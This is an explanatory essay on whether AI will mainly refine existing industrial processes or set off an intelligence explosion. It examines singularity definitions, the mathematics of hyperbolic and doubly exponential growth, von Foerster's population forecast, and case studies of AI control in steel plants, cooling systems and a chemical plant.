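# Will AI mainly optimise existing processes, or bring an abrupt singularity?

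## The claim and what it denies

People who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change the economy disagree about how. One forecast is that companies and public bodies will use AI mainly to do what they already do, but more cheaply, faster and with fewer mistakes. Change may then be fast, but it will be finite and continuous. The rival forecast is that AI will set off a sudden, self-reinforcing leap, usually called the singularity, because machines will repeatedly design better machines.

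Steelmaking is an example of the first future. The converter, the vessel where molten iron becomes steel, is too hot to look into, so for decades crews judged its state by experience. Nanjing Steel, in eastern China, now predicts the furnace temperature from sensor readings, using a model it developed with the technology company Huawei. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) credits the system with a rise of more than ten percentage points in the share of first-grade hot metal and a 12 per cent cut in energy per unit of output. The energy figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zhu (2026), in *活力中国调研行｜AI助力炼钢提“智”增“绿”*, reports from the same plant that it means energy per unit of output *value*. The company has been concentrating on advanced special steels, so more expensive products could explain part of the fall, and neither report gives a starting year. The evidence is clearer at Bao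 Gang United Steel in Inner Mongolia, where, according to Xinhua, an AI system has cut the average smelting cycle by a minute and a half and reduced the use of oxygen and raw materials. Both plants still make steel in basically the same way.

There is no example of an abrupt singularity yet. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory's AI system designs its own successor, which then designs the next system better and faster. After some rounds of this, the engineers can no longer explain the newest design or predict what the next one will be able to do.

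AI in late 2026 can already do much more than watch furnaces. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the International Monetary Fund a list of examples in October, reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). According to the list, AI systems write software more capably than the vast majority of engineers. Researchers have used them to propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture, and in many cases the systems supplied core insights. Biologists use AI systems to design viruses from scratch, and the systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own. They still have trouble with open-ended research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports tests in which expert reviewers flatly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

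### Where the idea of a singularity comes from

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

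The word "singularity" comes from a conversation with John von Neumann that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. They had discussed technology speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word to Good's mechanism. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, while people run experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater-than-human intelligence would open a similar gap between itself and people, who would reach a point "where our models must be discarded". Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

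The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil Library), describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil's evidence is a long record of exponential growth (growth at a constant percentage rate), and in some cases the rate itself has risen. He estimated that the pace of progress doubles every decade, which would give the twenty-first century about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He also expected people to merge with their machines, whereas Good had expected machines to far surpass people.

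### Four meanings of one word

These three authors described different things, and later writers added more. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, four of which matter for the dispute with the optimisation view.

Kurzweil's version is accelerating change, in which technology feeds on itself, so each decade brings more change than the last. Vinge's is a horizon beyond which people can't predict events, because the minds driving them are smarter than the minds trying to foresee them. Good's is the intelligence explosion, in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI, so machine ability rises rapidly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that the mild versions of these ideas support one another, while the strong versions contradict one another.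 For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a prediction that Vinge's horizon rules out. They also assume that progress will follow the same curve after much faster minds take it over.

The remaining meaning is growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Chalmers (2010) gives an example in *The Singularity*. Suppose AI systems design computer chips, and every two years of their working time doubles their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which the number of doublings would be infinite. Chalmers does not believe this can happen, since finite energy is enough to prevent it. But he adds that the process might continue to the limits of physics, and that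 human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

Sandberg found few if any people who thought the infinite version of the singularity plausible, and complained that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they take "singularity" in its mathematical sense. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, said that the name did not require anything to become infinite, and Kurzweil also expected growth rates to stay finite.

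Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity" and breaks the case for it into steps. He argues that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human. AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after, and AI far beyond that soon after again, unless a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention intervenes. By "soon after" he means within decades, which he chose as a cautious figure, though he thought "within years" was also reasonable. The argument does not require an overnight change.

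Public speakers in 2026 use "singularity" in more than one of these senses. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes Altman saying in July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." By December, according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, he was placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Clark told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun, by which he meant scientific and technical progress so quick that people struggle to keep up. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, answered Altman with a stricter test: a machine must repeatedly improve itself and exceed human intelligence. They argue that current models fail it because a model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends. This requires more than Good did, since his machine only has to design a better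 successor and need not rewrite itself while running. Their stronger point is that people still start every round of training. As Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so evidence cannot settle whether it "has begun" until speakers say which meaning they intend.

### The optimisation view as an argument

People usually express the opposing view as an attitude, that AI is a tool and tools make work more efficient. The view has six premises when written out as an argument.

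1. Infinite speed is not a real possibility.
2. Most use of AI refines work that people already do.
3. Refinement brings bounded gains.
4. Adoption takes years.
5. Earlier general-purpose technologies followed this course.
6. AI's help with AI research does not overturn the other premises.

The conclusion is that AI will bring finite, continuous change, mainly by improving existing processes. In premise 5, a general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did.

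People can hold some of these premises without the others. Kapoor and colleagues, who see AI as a normal technology, accept premise 4. They think the pace of human and organisational change limits the transformation of society more than the pace of AI progress does. Yet they expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they consider recursive self-improvement an open question and think researchers should measure it.

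The premises also differ in how much they contribute to the argument. Premise 1 is sound but adds very little, because it rules out only one of the four meanings of "singularity", and hardly anyone defends that one. Everyday evidence supports Premise 3. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* estimates that proven uses of AI could lower energy costs in energy-intensive industries by 3 to 10 percentage points, a worthwhile but plainly limited gain. However, limits on each process do not by themselves limit the economy, because one improvement can follow another. Premise 4 concerns delay, and a slow start is compatible with a very large effect later. Premise 5 is an inference from a handful of cases, none of which involved a technology that could do research.

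The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 6. If AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further, then bounded savings in steel plants and slow adoption in offices are evidence only about the part of the economy where the explosion isn't happening.

### Between the two futures

The two forecasts sound like opposites that cover every case. They do not, and some economic terms help to show why.

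World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, and economists use the term "explosive growth" only for annual rates of about 30 per cent or more. At a constant rate, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 |

Growth is finite and continuous in every row of the table, including the last, where the economy grows about 700-fold within a generation. So a defender of the optimisation view who says only that change will be "finite and continuous" has claimed almost nothing. To disagree in substance with people who expect a singularity, the defender must also claim that growth will stay near the rates in the top rows.

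Output can grow because people work more hours, because firms install more machines, or because the same hours and machines yield more. Economists call output per combined unit of labour and capital total factor productivity. In the standard textbook form, output is

*Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)*

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative weight of capital, and *A* is total factor productivity. If a steel company doubles its furnaces and its workforce and makes twice as much steel, *A* has not moved. If the same crew at the same furnaces makes 5 per cent more, *A* has risen by 5 per cent.

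Process improvements act mostly on *A*, and a single round of them has a limited effect on growth. Suppose, for illustration, that AI let every firm in the world make its present output with 12 per cent less labour and capital, and that this took ten years to spread. Output per unit of input would rise by a factor of 1/0.88, or about 14 per cent. That would add roughly 1.3 percentage points a year to growth over the decade, after which growth would fall back to its old rate. On the optimisation view, AI's effect would be a temporary rise in growth like this one. Growth stays high only if further rounds of improvement keep arriving, and it accelerates only if they arrive faster or get bigger.

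Suddenness is a separate matter from growth. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine ability rises at a constant rate. People are poor at telling apart abilities far below their own, so they notice little until the machines cross the narrow range of human ability, when progress seems to leap. An explosion can also be slow. Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", perhaps shorter than 100 hours, from a "soft takeoff" that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might never agree on.

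The two futures can also overlap, because an intelligence explosion could start with the optimisation of an existing process, AI training. Engineers try to reduce its costs, delays and errors, as they would in any industrial process, and this work is also the first step in Good's loop. Vinge imagined the researchers protesting afterwards that they had been "just tweaking some parameters". Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates improvements in AI software, chip technology and chip production, and considers a case in which the software improvements alone are enough for rapid and accelerating progress.

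### What "mainly" could measure

The word "mainly" has the same weakness. One possible measure is the number of uses. Beijing Shougang, another steelmaker in Xinhua's report, has deployed 45 AI agents and 929 "intelligent application scenarios" since the start of 2026. By that measure, refinement is probably well ahead, but the count doesn't show how much more or better steel the company makes. Another possible measure is spending, but that reflects what buyers and investors expect from AI, and they may expect too much or too little.

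Of the three measures, effect on output comes closest to what the two sides disagree about, and it can lead to a different conclusion from the other two. If 990 of a thousand uses of AI each slightly reduce an office's costs, and the other ten shorten the time needed to develop the next generation of AI, then 99 per cent of the uses are ordinary efficiency gains. But the ten could still account for nearly all the growth that follows if they set off a feedback loop. If they run into a bottleneck, the 990 may matter more. Effect on output is also the hardest measure to observe early, because such a loop adds little to output in its first few rounds.

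## The difference between rapid change and a singularity

Premise 1 of the optimisation view is that infinite speed is not a real possibility. This refers to a mathematical singularity, a date at which a modelled quantity becomes infinite. On a graph, the curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, and never crosses it. Some kinds of growth have no such date, even though they are much faster for most of their course than kinds that do.

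### Four kinds of growth

Researchers who model self-improving AI often start from one equation:

*dA/dt = k · A^r*

Here *A* is a measure of AI capability (in the earlier textbook formula it was total factor productivity), *dA/dt* is the speed at which capability rises, and *k* is a positive constant. The exponent *r* sets how strongly present capability affects that speed. At *r* = 0, present capability has no effect, and *A* rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. At *r* = 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, doubling *A* more than doubles the speed, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

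If *r* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If *A* starts at 1 and takes five years to reach 2, it reaches 4 after another two and a half years, 8 after another year and a quarter, and so on. The times of these infinitely many doublings add up to ten years, so *A* goes to infinity as *t* approaches ten years. The formula is *A* = 10/(10 − *t*), with *t* in years. Its graph is a hyperbola, which is why this is called hyperbolic growth.

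The same thing happens for any *r* above 1. At *r* = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the previous one, and all of them together take about 15 times as long as the first. At *r* = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many of them take infinite time. When *r* is above 1, the singularity arrives at time *A*₀^(1−*r*) / (*k*(*r* − 1)), where *A*₀ is the starting value.

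Hyperbolic growth can look slow for a long time. The table compares the ten-year hyperbola with a quantity that doubles every year.

| Years passed | Doubling every year, 2^t | Hyperbola, 10/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 955 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 1,017 | 1,000 |
| 9.999 | 1,023 | 10,000 |

The exponential curve stays above the hyperbola until about the last four days of the ten years. After nine years, the exponential has grown 512-fold and the hyperbola tenfold. Only the hyperbola reaches infinity at the end of the tenth year, so faster growth doesn't mean that a curve will reach infinity.

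The fourth kind, doubly exponential growth, lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Its exponent grows exponentially, as in the sequence 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536, where each number is the square of the one before. The percentage growth rate keeps rising, as in hyperbolic growth, but the value stays finite at every date. No value of *r* in the equation above produces doubly exponential growth.

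### A test for infinity

That gap in the equation matters, because anyone who uses it will conclude that all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the conclusion comes from the choice of equation. He replaces *k · A^r* with any rule *f(A)* that gives the speed of improvement at each level of capability. The time needed for a small gain is the size of the gain divided by the speed, so the time needed to climb from the starting value to infinity is

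*∫ 1/f(A) dA*, taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

If this integral converges, meaning it is finite, the model has a singularity on that date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed must also stay above zero throughout, or growth would stall before reaching infinity.

His counterexample is *f(A)* = *A* log *A*. The percentage growth rate is now log *A*, which rises without limit, so growth is faster than exponential. But the integral of 1/(*A* log *A*) is log(log *A*), which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly, so *A* does not reach infinity in finite time. Its growth is doubly exponential. A quantity that starts at 10 and follows this rule, with time in years, exceeds 500 after one year and 24 million after two, and has 21 digits after three.

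Such a rule could arise if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of *A*. Ord concedes that the conditions are delicate. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 would bring the singularity back, and duplicated work or harder problems could make growth slower than it would be under this rule. According to Ord, Kurzweil also thought *A* log *A* more plausible than a power above 1, and believed doubly exponential growth was already visible in the long-run record. Kurzweil found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

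*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a test for which kind of growth is under way, which companies could run on their records of computing power, energy use and benchmark scores. The test estimates the percentage increase in the rate of improvement when capability rises by 1 per cent. In a power-law model this number is the exponent *r*, and a value that stays above 1 by some fixed margin guarantees a singularity.

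A test value above 1 over a limited period does not guarantee a singularity, because the condition for one depends on the whole curve up to infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued smoothly, the measure would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year. The test value would always stay above 1 but fall ever closer to it, and there would be no singularity. Ord still counts a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

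Jafari and colleagues have a stronger argument when they turn to physical limits. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and a data centre has only so much power, cooling and memory bandwidth. If improvement depends on these resources and their supply is limited, the speed of improvement is limited too, which rules out a singularity whatever the exponent was earlier.

### Improvement in rounds

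All these equations model improvement as smooth, but AI research moves in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound grows in steps of about a tenth of a second. Most listeners don't notice steps that short, so a smooth equation describes the growth well. The rounds in AI research can last months or years.

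The stepwise version of the model is

*A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))*

where *n* counts completed rounds. Take *f(A)* = *A*² and start from 1. The values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The smooth equation with the same rule goes from 1 to infinity in the time of a single round, at the end of which the stepwise version has reached 2. Later growth is doubly exponential, so it soon becomes enormous, but it never becomes infinite. Only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. If rounds have a fixed length, no rule *f* can produce a singularity.

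A singularity therefore depends on whether the rounds get shorter. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics. He proves that capability reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to happen before some date, and the second keeps capability from levelling off.

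One of Ord's examples, with some arithmetic added, shows how odd the boundary between rapid change and a singularity is. The rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If *A* starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or just over two years. But there is no singularity, because the total length of the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is not finite.

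In the other example, round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The rounds take a little over 100 years in total, while the gains add up without limit, so this process has a singularity. A year before the singularity, the process has gone through about 10^200 rounds, but *A* has risen by only about 460. Anyone living through it would have seen a century of unremarkable progress, whereas the process without a singularity would have overwhelmed them in its third year.

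### The shortest possible round

Ord traces Chalmers's example of AI systems that design faster chips for themselves to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In 1985, Solomonoff described a version with the same timetable, in which the first doubling takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite at year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed can become infinite without doubling each time. If the first round takes two years and the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, speed becomes infinite after about 3.3 years, but if it is only *n* times as fast, speed never becomes infinite.

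These models depend on rounds becoming arbitrarily short. In Solomonoff's version, the 27th doubling takes less than a second, in which the machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. If no round could be shorter than one month, the first five doublings would still finish at 3.875 years. The sixth would take a month instead of about three weeks, and every later one would also take a month. By year 4 there would be six doublings, a 64-fold rise, and growth from then on would be exponential. The result depends heavily on the minimum length of a round.

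| Shortest possible round | Size at year 4 (start = 1) | Growth per year after that |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 8 | 2-fold |
| One month | 64 | 4,096-fold |
| One day | 2,048 | a factor with 110 digits |

None of these rows contains a singularity. With a floor of one year, computing speed doubles annually, which is rapid but has precedent in the industry. With a floor of one month, computing speed passes a billion times its starting level by year 6. With a floor of one day, growth would reach some physical limit almost at once.

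Ord thinks a floor of some kind is very likely. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines might take decades to develop, while a better way of training models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives the model instructions and tools) in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so Ord expects the gains from rewriting it to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

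A delay has the same effect in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Its example starts with a capability that doubles in about four and a half months and an exponent of 1.39, which are illustrative figures and not a forecast. With these figures, the smooth equation reaches infinity after about 17 months. If an improvement has to wait three months for deployment before it can help with further research, the singularity disappears, as it does for any fixed delay, however short. Growth is then doubly exponential in the long run, with the number of digits in *A* doubling about every 6.4 months. The proof assumes that all feedback passes through the delay, so it does not cover a system that could also improve itself instantly through some other route.

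Li and colleagues also studied what happens when improvements arrive at random times, this time without the delay. Whether there is a singularity still depends only on whether the exponent is above 1, but the single date becomes a wide range. If each improvement doubles capability, the average date is 19 months away, with a 90 per cent chance that the actual date falls between about 10 and 32 months. As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty stays just as large in proportion to the time left, even for an observer who knows every parameter. A precise date for a singularity would therefore be suspect even if the model were correct.

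### Measures that can reach infinity

One measure of AI performance could become infinite without breaking the laws of physics. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. A machine that fails on one task in 100 averages 100 tasks between failures, and one that fails on one in 10,000 averages 10,000. If it never fails, the average is infinite. Measured as a success rate, the same progress runs from 99 per cent to 99.99 per cent to 100 per cent, and the last step is a rise of only 0.01 percentage points.

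Ord applies this to a popular measure of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would take. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, which are routine professional jobs on a computer. The system might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and other systems could still do harder work with less computing power. A rising time horizon would not necessarily shorten the rounds of AI research either, because it does not measure how fast a system works.

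The choice of scale also determines whether progress looks exponential. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means about ten to one odds of winning, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Whether there is a singularity depends less on the scale. If the odds became infinite on some date, the rating would too, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. Switching scales changes whether a singularity appears only when one of the scales has a maximum, as a success rate does.

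### How an explosion would end

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases if rounds have a minimum length and capability has a ceiling. At first, progress is exponential at a pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, the growth rate stops rising and progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate than before. Finally, progress levels off as there is less left to improve.

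The plateau could come from limits that have little to do with perfect intelligence. An ideal reasoner would still have to run experiments to learn about the world. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use that chip inefficiently. Training data leaves out much of what people know but never write down. An explosion that began with one kind of chip and one kind of network might therefore stop well short of the intellect Good imagined. It might also stop far above any human, and the mathematics does not determine which would happen.

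Early measurements would be little help in predicting where AI capability will level off. In the standard equation for growth with a ceiling, *dA/dt = kA − kA²/K*, capability *A* levels off at *K*. When *A* is 1 per cent of *K*, the growth rate is 99 per cent of what it would be without a ceiling, and most AI benchmarks would be too noisy to show the difference. The growth rate falls to half of what it would be without a ceiling only when *A* reaches half of *K*.

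### Two thousand years of population

Hyperbolic models have had one long test outside AI, on the growth of the human population. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains why such a model might fit. Once somebody has an idea, any number of people can use it, so a larger population produces more ideas for everyone. For most of history, better technology also allowed the land to feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer's model therefore predicts that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the equation above with *r* = 2.

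Historical population estimates support the acceleration. DeLong (2019), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, a commentary on Kremer's paper, quotes Kremer's estimates of about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC and 170 million in the year 1. The population doubled about every 2,500 years in the first period and about every 570 years in the second. Constant exponential growth cannot produce that pattern. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more people at the start had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the population curve alone, since many different equations can produce a curve that bends upwards.

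The record is a poor guide to dates, though. An exact hyperbola through the first two of those estimates reaches infinity in about 217 BC. Ancient population figures are rough, and the strength of the feedback may have changed over ten thousand years. Either problem can move the date by centuries.

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the best-known attempt to date a singularity in *Science* in 1960. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) describes how they fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found that the best fit had an exponent of about 2. On that curve, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) gives the calculation's margin as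 five and a half years either way.

The date has now passed, and the world population is about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The forecast did well for a long time. Umpleby titled a 1987 article in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and a historian whom Gibbs interviewed says the forecast began to fail around 1993. Population growth had begun to slow much earlier, in the 1960s, according to a summary of Alexander (2019), in *1960*. Both accounts can be true because a total can stay near a curve for decades after its growth starts to weaken, so the total alone would still have supported the model in 1990.

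Even the margin of error implied too much precision. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the model, notes that a slightly different curve, with the population becoming infinite in about 2100, also fits the data reasonably well.

Population stopped growing hyperbolically before it reached any physical limit. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. More people still produced more ideas, and more ideas still produced more food, but more food no longer led to more people. A feedback loop can therefore fail at its weakest link, far below any limit set by energy or land. This is the case's most useful argument for the optimisation view, and it applies to feedback loops in general without relying on a premise about infinity.

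Alexander suggests that AI could repair the broken connection. A company cannot quickly turn money into more human researchers, but it could buy computers that do research and use the proceeds to buy more, so birth rates would no longer limit research. We cannot tell from the history of population whether some other connection in the AI loop would break.

Ord's theorem implies that no birth rate could have produced an infinite population by 2026 or any other year. Human generation time has a minimum, because people need well over a decade to grow up and have children. Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in the infinite outcome, and Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that he expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold the population down first.

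### What premise 1 proves

Today's modellers treat infinity in much the same way. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Li and colleagues took their equation from a working paper on automating AI research, and report that its authors interpret the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down. Such modellers claim that a hyperbola might describe part of the path better than an exponential does, just as an exponential describes the early weeks of an epidemic even though no epidemic can infect more people than exist.

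So premise 1 is true, and the argument for it is stronger than the usual appeal to finite energy. If each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, that rules out a mathematical singularity, even with unlimited energy and unlimited room for better designs. But the premise, like the earlier table of growth rates, doesn't settle how fast AI will improve. If each round improves an AI system by 10 per cent, its capability grows by 21 per cent a year when rounds take six months, and roughly triples each year when they take one month.

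Calling AI progress "continuous" does not do much to support the optimisation view either, because a hyperbola is continuous until the date when it goes to infinity. Slow progress can also be discontinuous, since AI capability jumps a little whenever a company releases a new model.

A finite process can also be abrupt without a continually rising growth rate. Ord asks what would happen if AI made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else. The growth rate would not keep rising and there would be no singularity, but a decade of advances would arrive every year. A government that reviewed its AI rules once a year would face ten years' worth of change at each review. This is close to Vinge's horizon, and premise 1 does not rule it out. A defender of the optimisation view who argues that progress will not be abrupt because it is finite must also show that rounds of AI research will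 stay long or bring small gains, or that the plateau is near.

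## What optimising an existing process means

Process optimisation means getting the same product with less cost, time or error, without changing the basic way of making it. Premise 3 of the optimisation view, that refinement brings bounded gains, is about this kind of change. In a factory, unlike in AI research, engineers can often calculate how much is left to gain, and the premise relies on this. People often use "process optimisation" for three other kinds of change too, which have different limits.

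### Four changes to one factory

Engineers at a biscuit factory might use AI to find the oven temperature and belt speed that waste the least gas and burn the fewest biscuits. This is process optimisation, because the biscuits, the oven and the order of the work stay the same.

The factory then buys a camera and a robot arm to replace two workers who removed broken biscuits by hand. If the robot does the job exactly as well as they did, the factory can save at most their wages, minus the cost of the robot.

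Process redesign means reorganising work around a new technology, as factories eventually did with electric motors. The biscuit company might replace the long oven with a dozen small ones, bake each morning what the shops ordered overnight, and close its warehouse, a saving it could not have made by adjusting the old oven.

Product innovation means making a good or service that did not exist before, such as a biscuit that stays crisp for a year without packaging. A percentage saving can't measure the value of a new product, because the product has no earlier cost to compare against.

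Real projects mix these changes. At Nanjing Steel, the furnace model is process optimisation. LiveNews.co.nz's *From Expertise to Intelligence* (2026), a reprinted company press release, also credits the company's AI and digital systems with halving the time it takes to develop new products. That optimises the development process, but the results are product innovations. The release reports cost savings of more than 100 million yuan (about $15 million) a year, without separating the part that came from cheaper steelmaking. A vice-president of China's steel trade association told Xinhua that AI's real value lies in redefining the whole chain from research to marketing. That would be redesign, whereas most of the results in the same article are optimisation.

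### How AI adjusts a plant

The usual method is a loop of measuring, predicting, choosing and checking. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one such loop in detail. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns which actions work best from their results. The team, from DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Google and the building-controls company Trane, used it to run the cooling plants of a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

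Such a plant chills water, pipes it around the building and releases the heat outdoors. Operators control it with setpoints, which are target values for things such as the chilled water's temperature. Every five minutes, the AI system takes in 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow and which machines are on. It generates about 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings. For each combination, a group of neural networks predicts how much energy the plant will use and whether the sensor readings will stay within 24 limits.

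The system discards every combination that seems likely to break a limit. It usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalising those for which the networks' predictions differ. Occasionally it tries a less certain option to collect new data. The building's control software checks each choice against safety rules before any machine acts on it. The networks retrain every day on all the data collected so far.

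In some conditions, the system ran the cooling towers harder than Trane's rules did, so that colder water carried heat away from the chillers. The towers used more energy, but the chillers' energy use fell by more.

A hot week needs more cooling whichever system runs the plant, so to measure the savings, Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rules. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. Over three months at each site, the AI cut energy use by 9 per cent on the campus and 13 per cent in the other building. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the test, so the savings at an average plant would probably be larger. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the results but points out that they come from two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

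The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand. Luo and colleagues suggest that the machines were then running close to full capacity, which left the AI less to decide.

### From advice to automatic control

An AI system can also leave the final decision to people. According to Zhu, the furnace model at Nanjing Steel forecasts the next two hours, and when something looks abnormal, the system warns staff and guides them on how to intervene.

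The chemical company ENEOS Materials first used an AI to advise operators at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, then let it control two valves on a distillation tower. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the system's supplier, Yokogawa, describes the change. The tower purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust the valves about every 15 minutes to keep the tower's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, which operators reviewed and entered themselves if they agreed. After that it controlled the valves directly, within fixed limits and with the plant's alarms and safety cut-offs still active.

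In early 2022, the AI ran the tower for 35 days with no manual takeover, and all of the product met its specification. The AI has now been in routine use for more than four years, which is much better evidence of reliability than a short trial. The change is also partly substitution, because the AI makes adjustments that operators used to make.

The companies report that the AI uses about 40 per cent less steam than manual control did. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's announcement (2023), this figure covers only the steam that had kept the liquid at the right level, not the plant's total energy use. ENEOS had also looked for a task that ordinary automatic controllers handled badly and left alone those they handled well, so the result gives no reason to expect the same percentage saving in the rest of the plant.

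### Where the loop fails

A plant can have years of records and still lack useful data. The old controllers in the cooling study followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly ever changed. Luo and colleagues found that their networks often learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand, without using the settings. These predictions were accurate but useless for choosing settings. New data came slowly, at about 300 samples a day.

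Records can also mislead because settings change together. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026) searches for cement-kiln settings that lower emissions of nitrogen oxides while keeping output and quality within limits. In the plant data, emissions tend to be higher when fuel flow and fan speed are higher, but the paper warns against assuming that one causes the other. Air and fuel flows depend on each other, and the effect of temperature can reverse. A setting that looks harmful in the records might make little difference if engineers changed it alone.

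Chip factories usually measure only a sample of their wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, because measuring is slow and expensive. Virtual metrology predicts properties such as the thickness of a film from sensor readings on the machine that made it, so the factory can correct the next run without waiting for a physical check. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists the main difficulties: there are few measured wafers to learn from, machines differ, and the process drifts.

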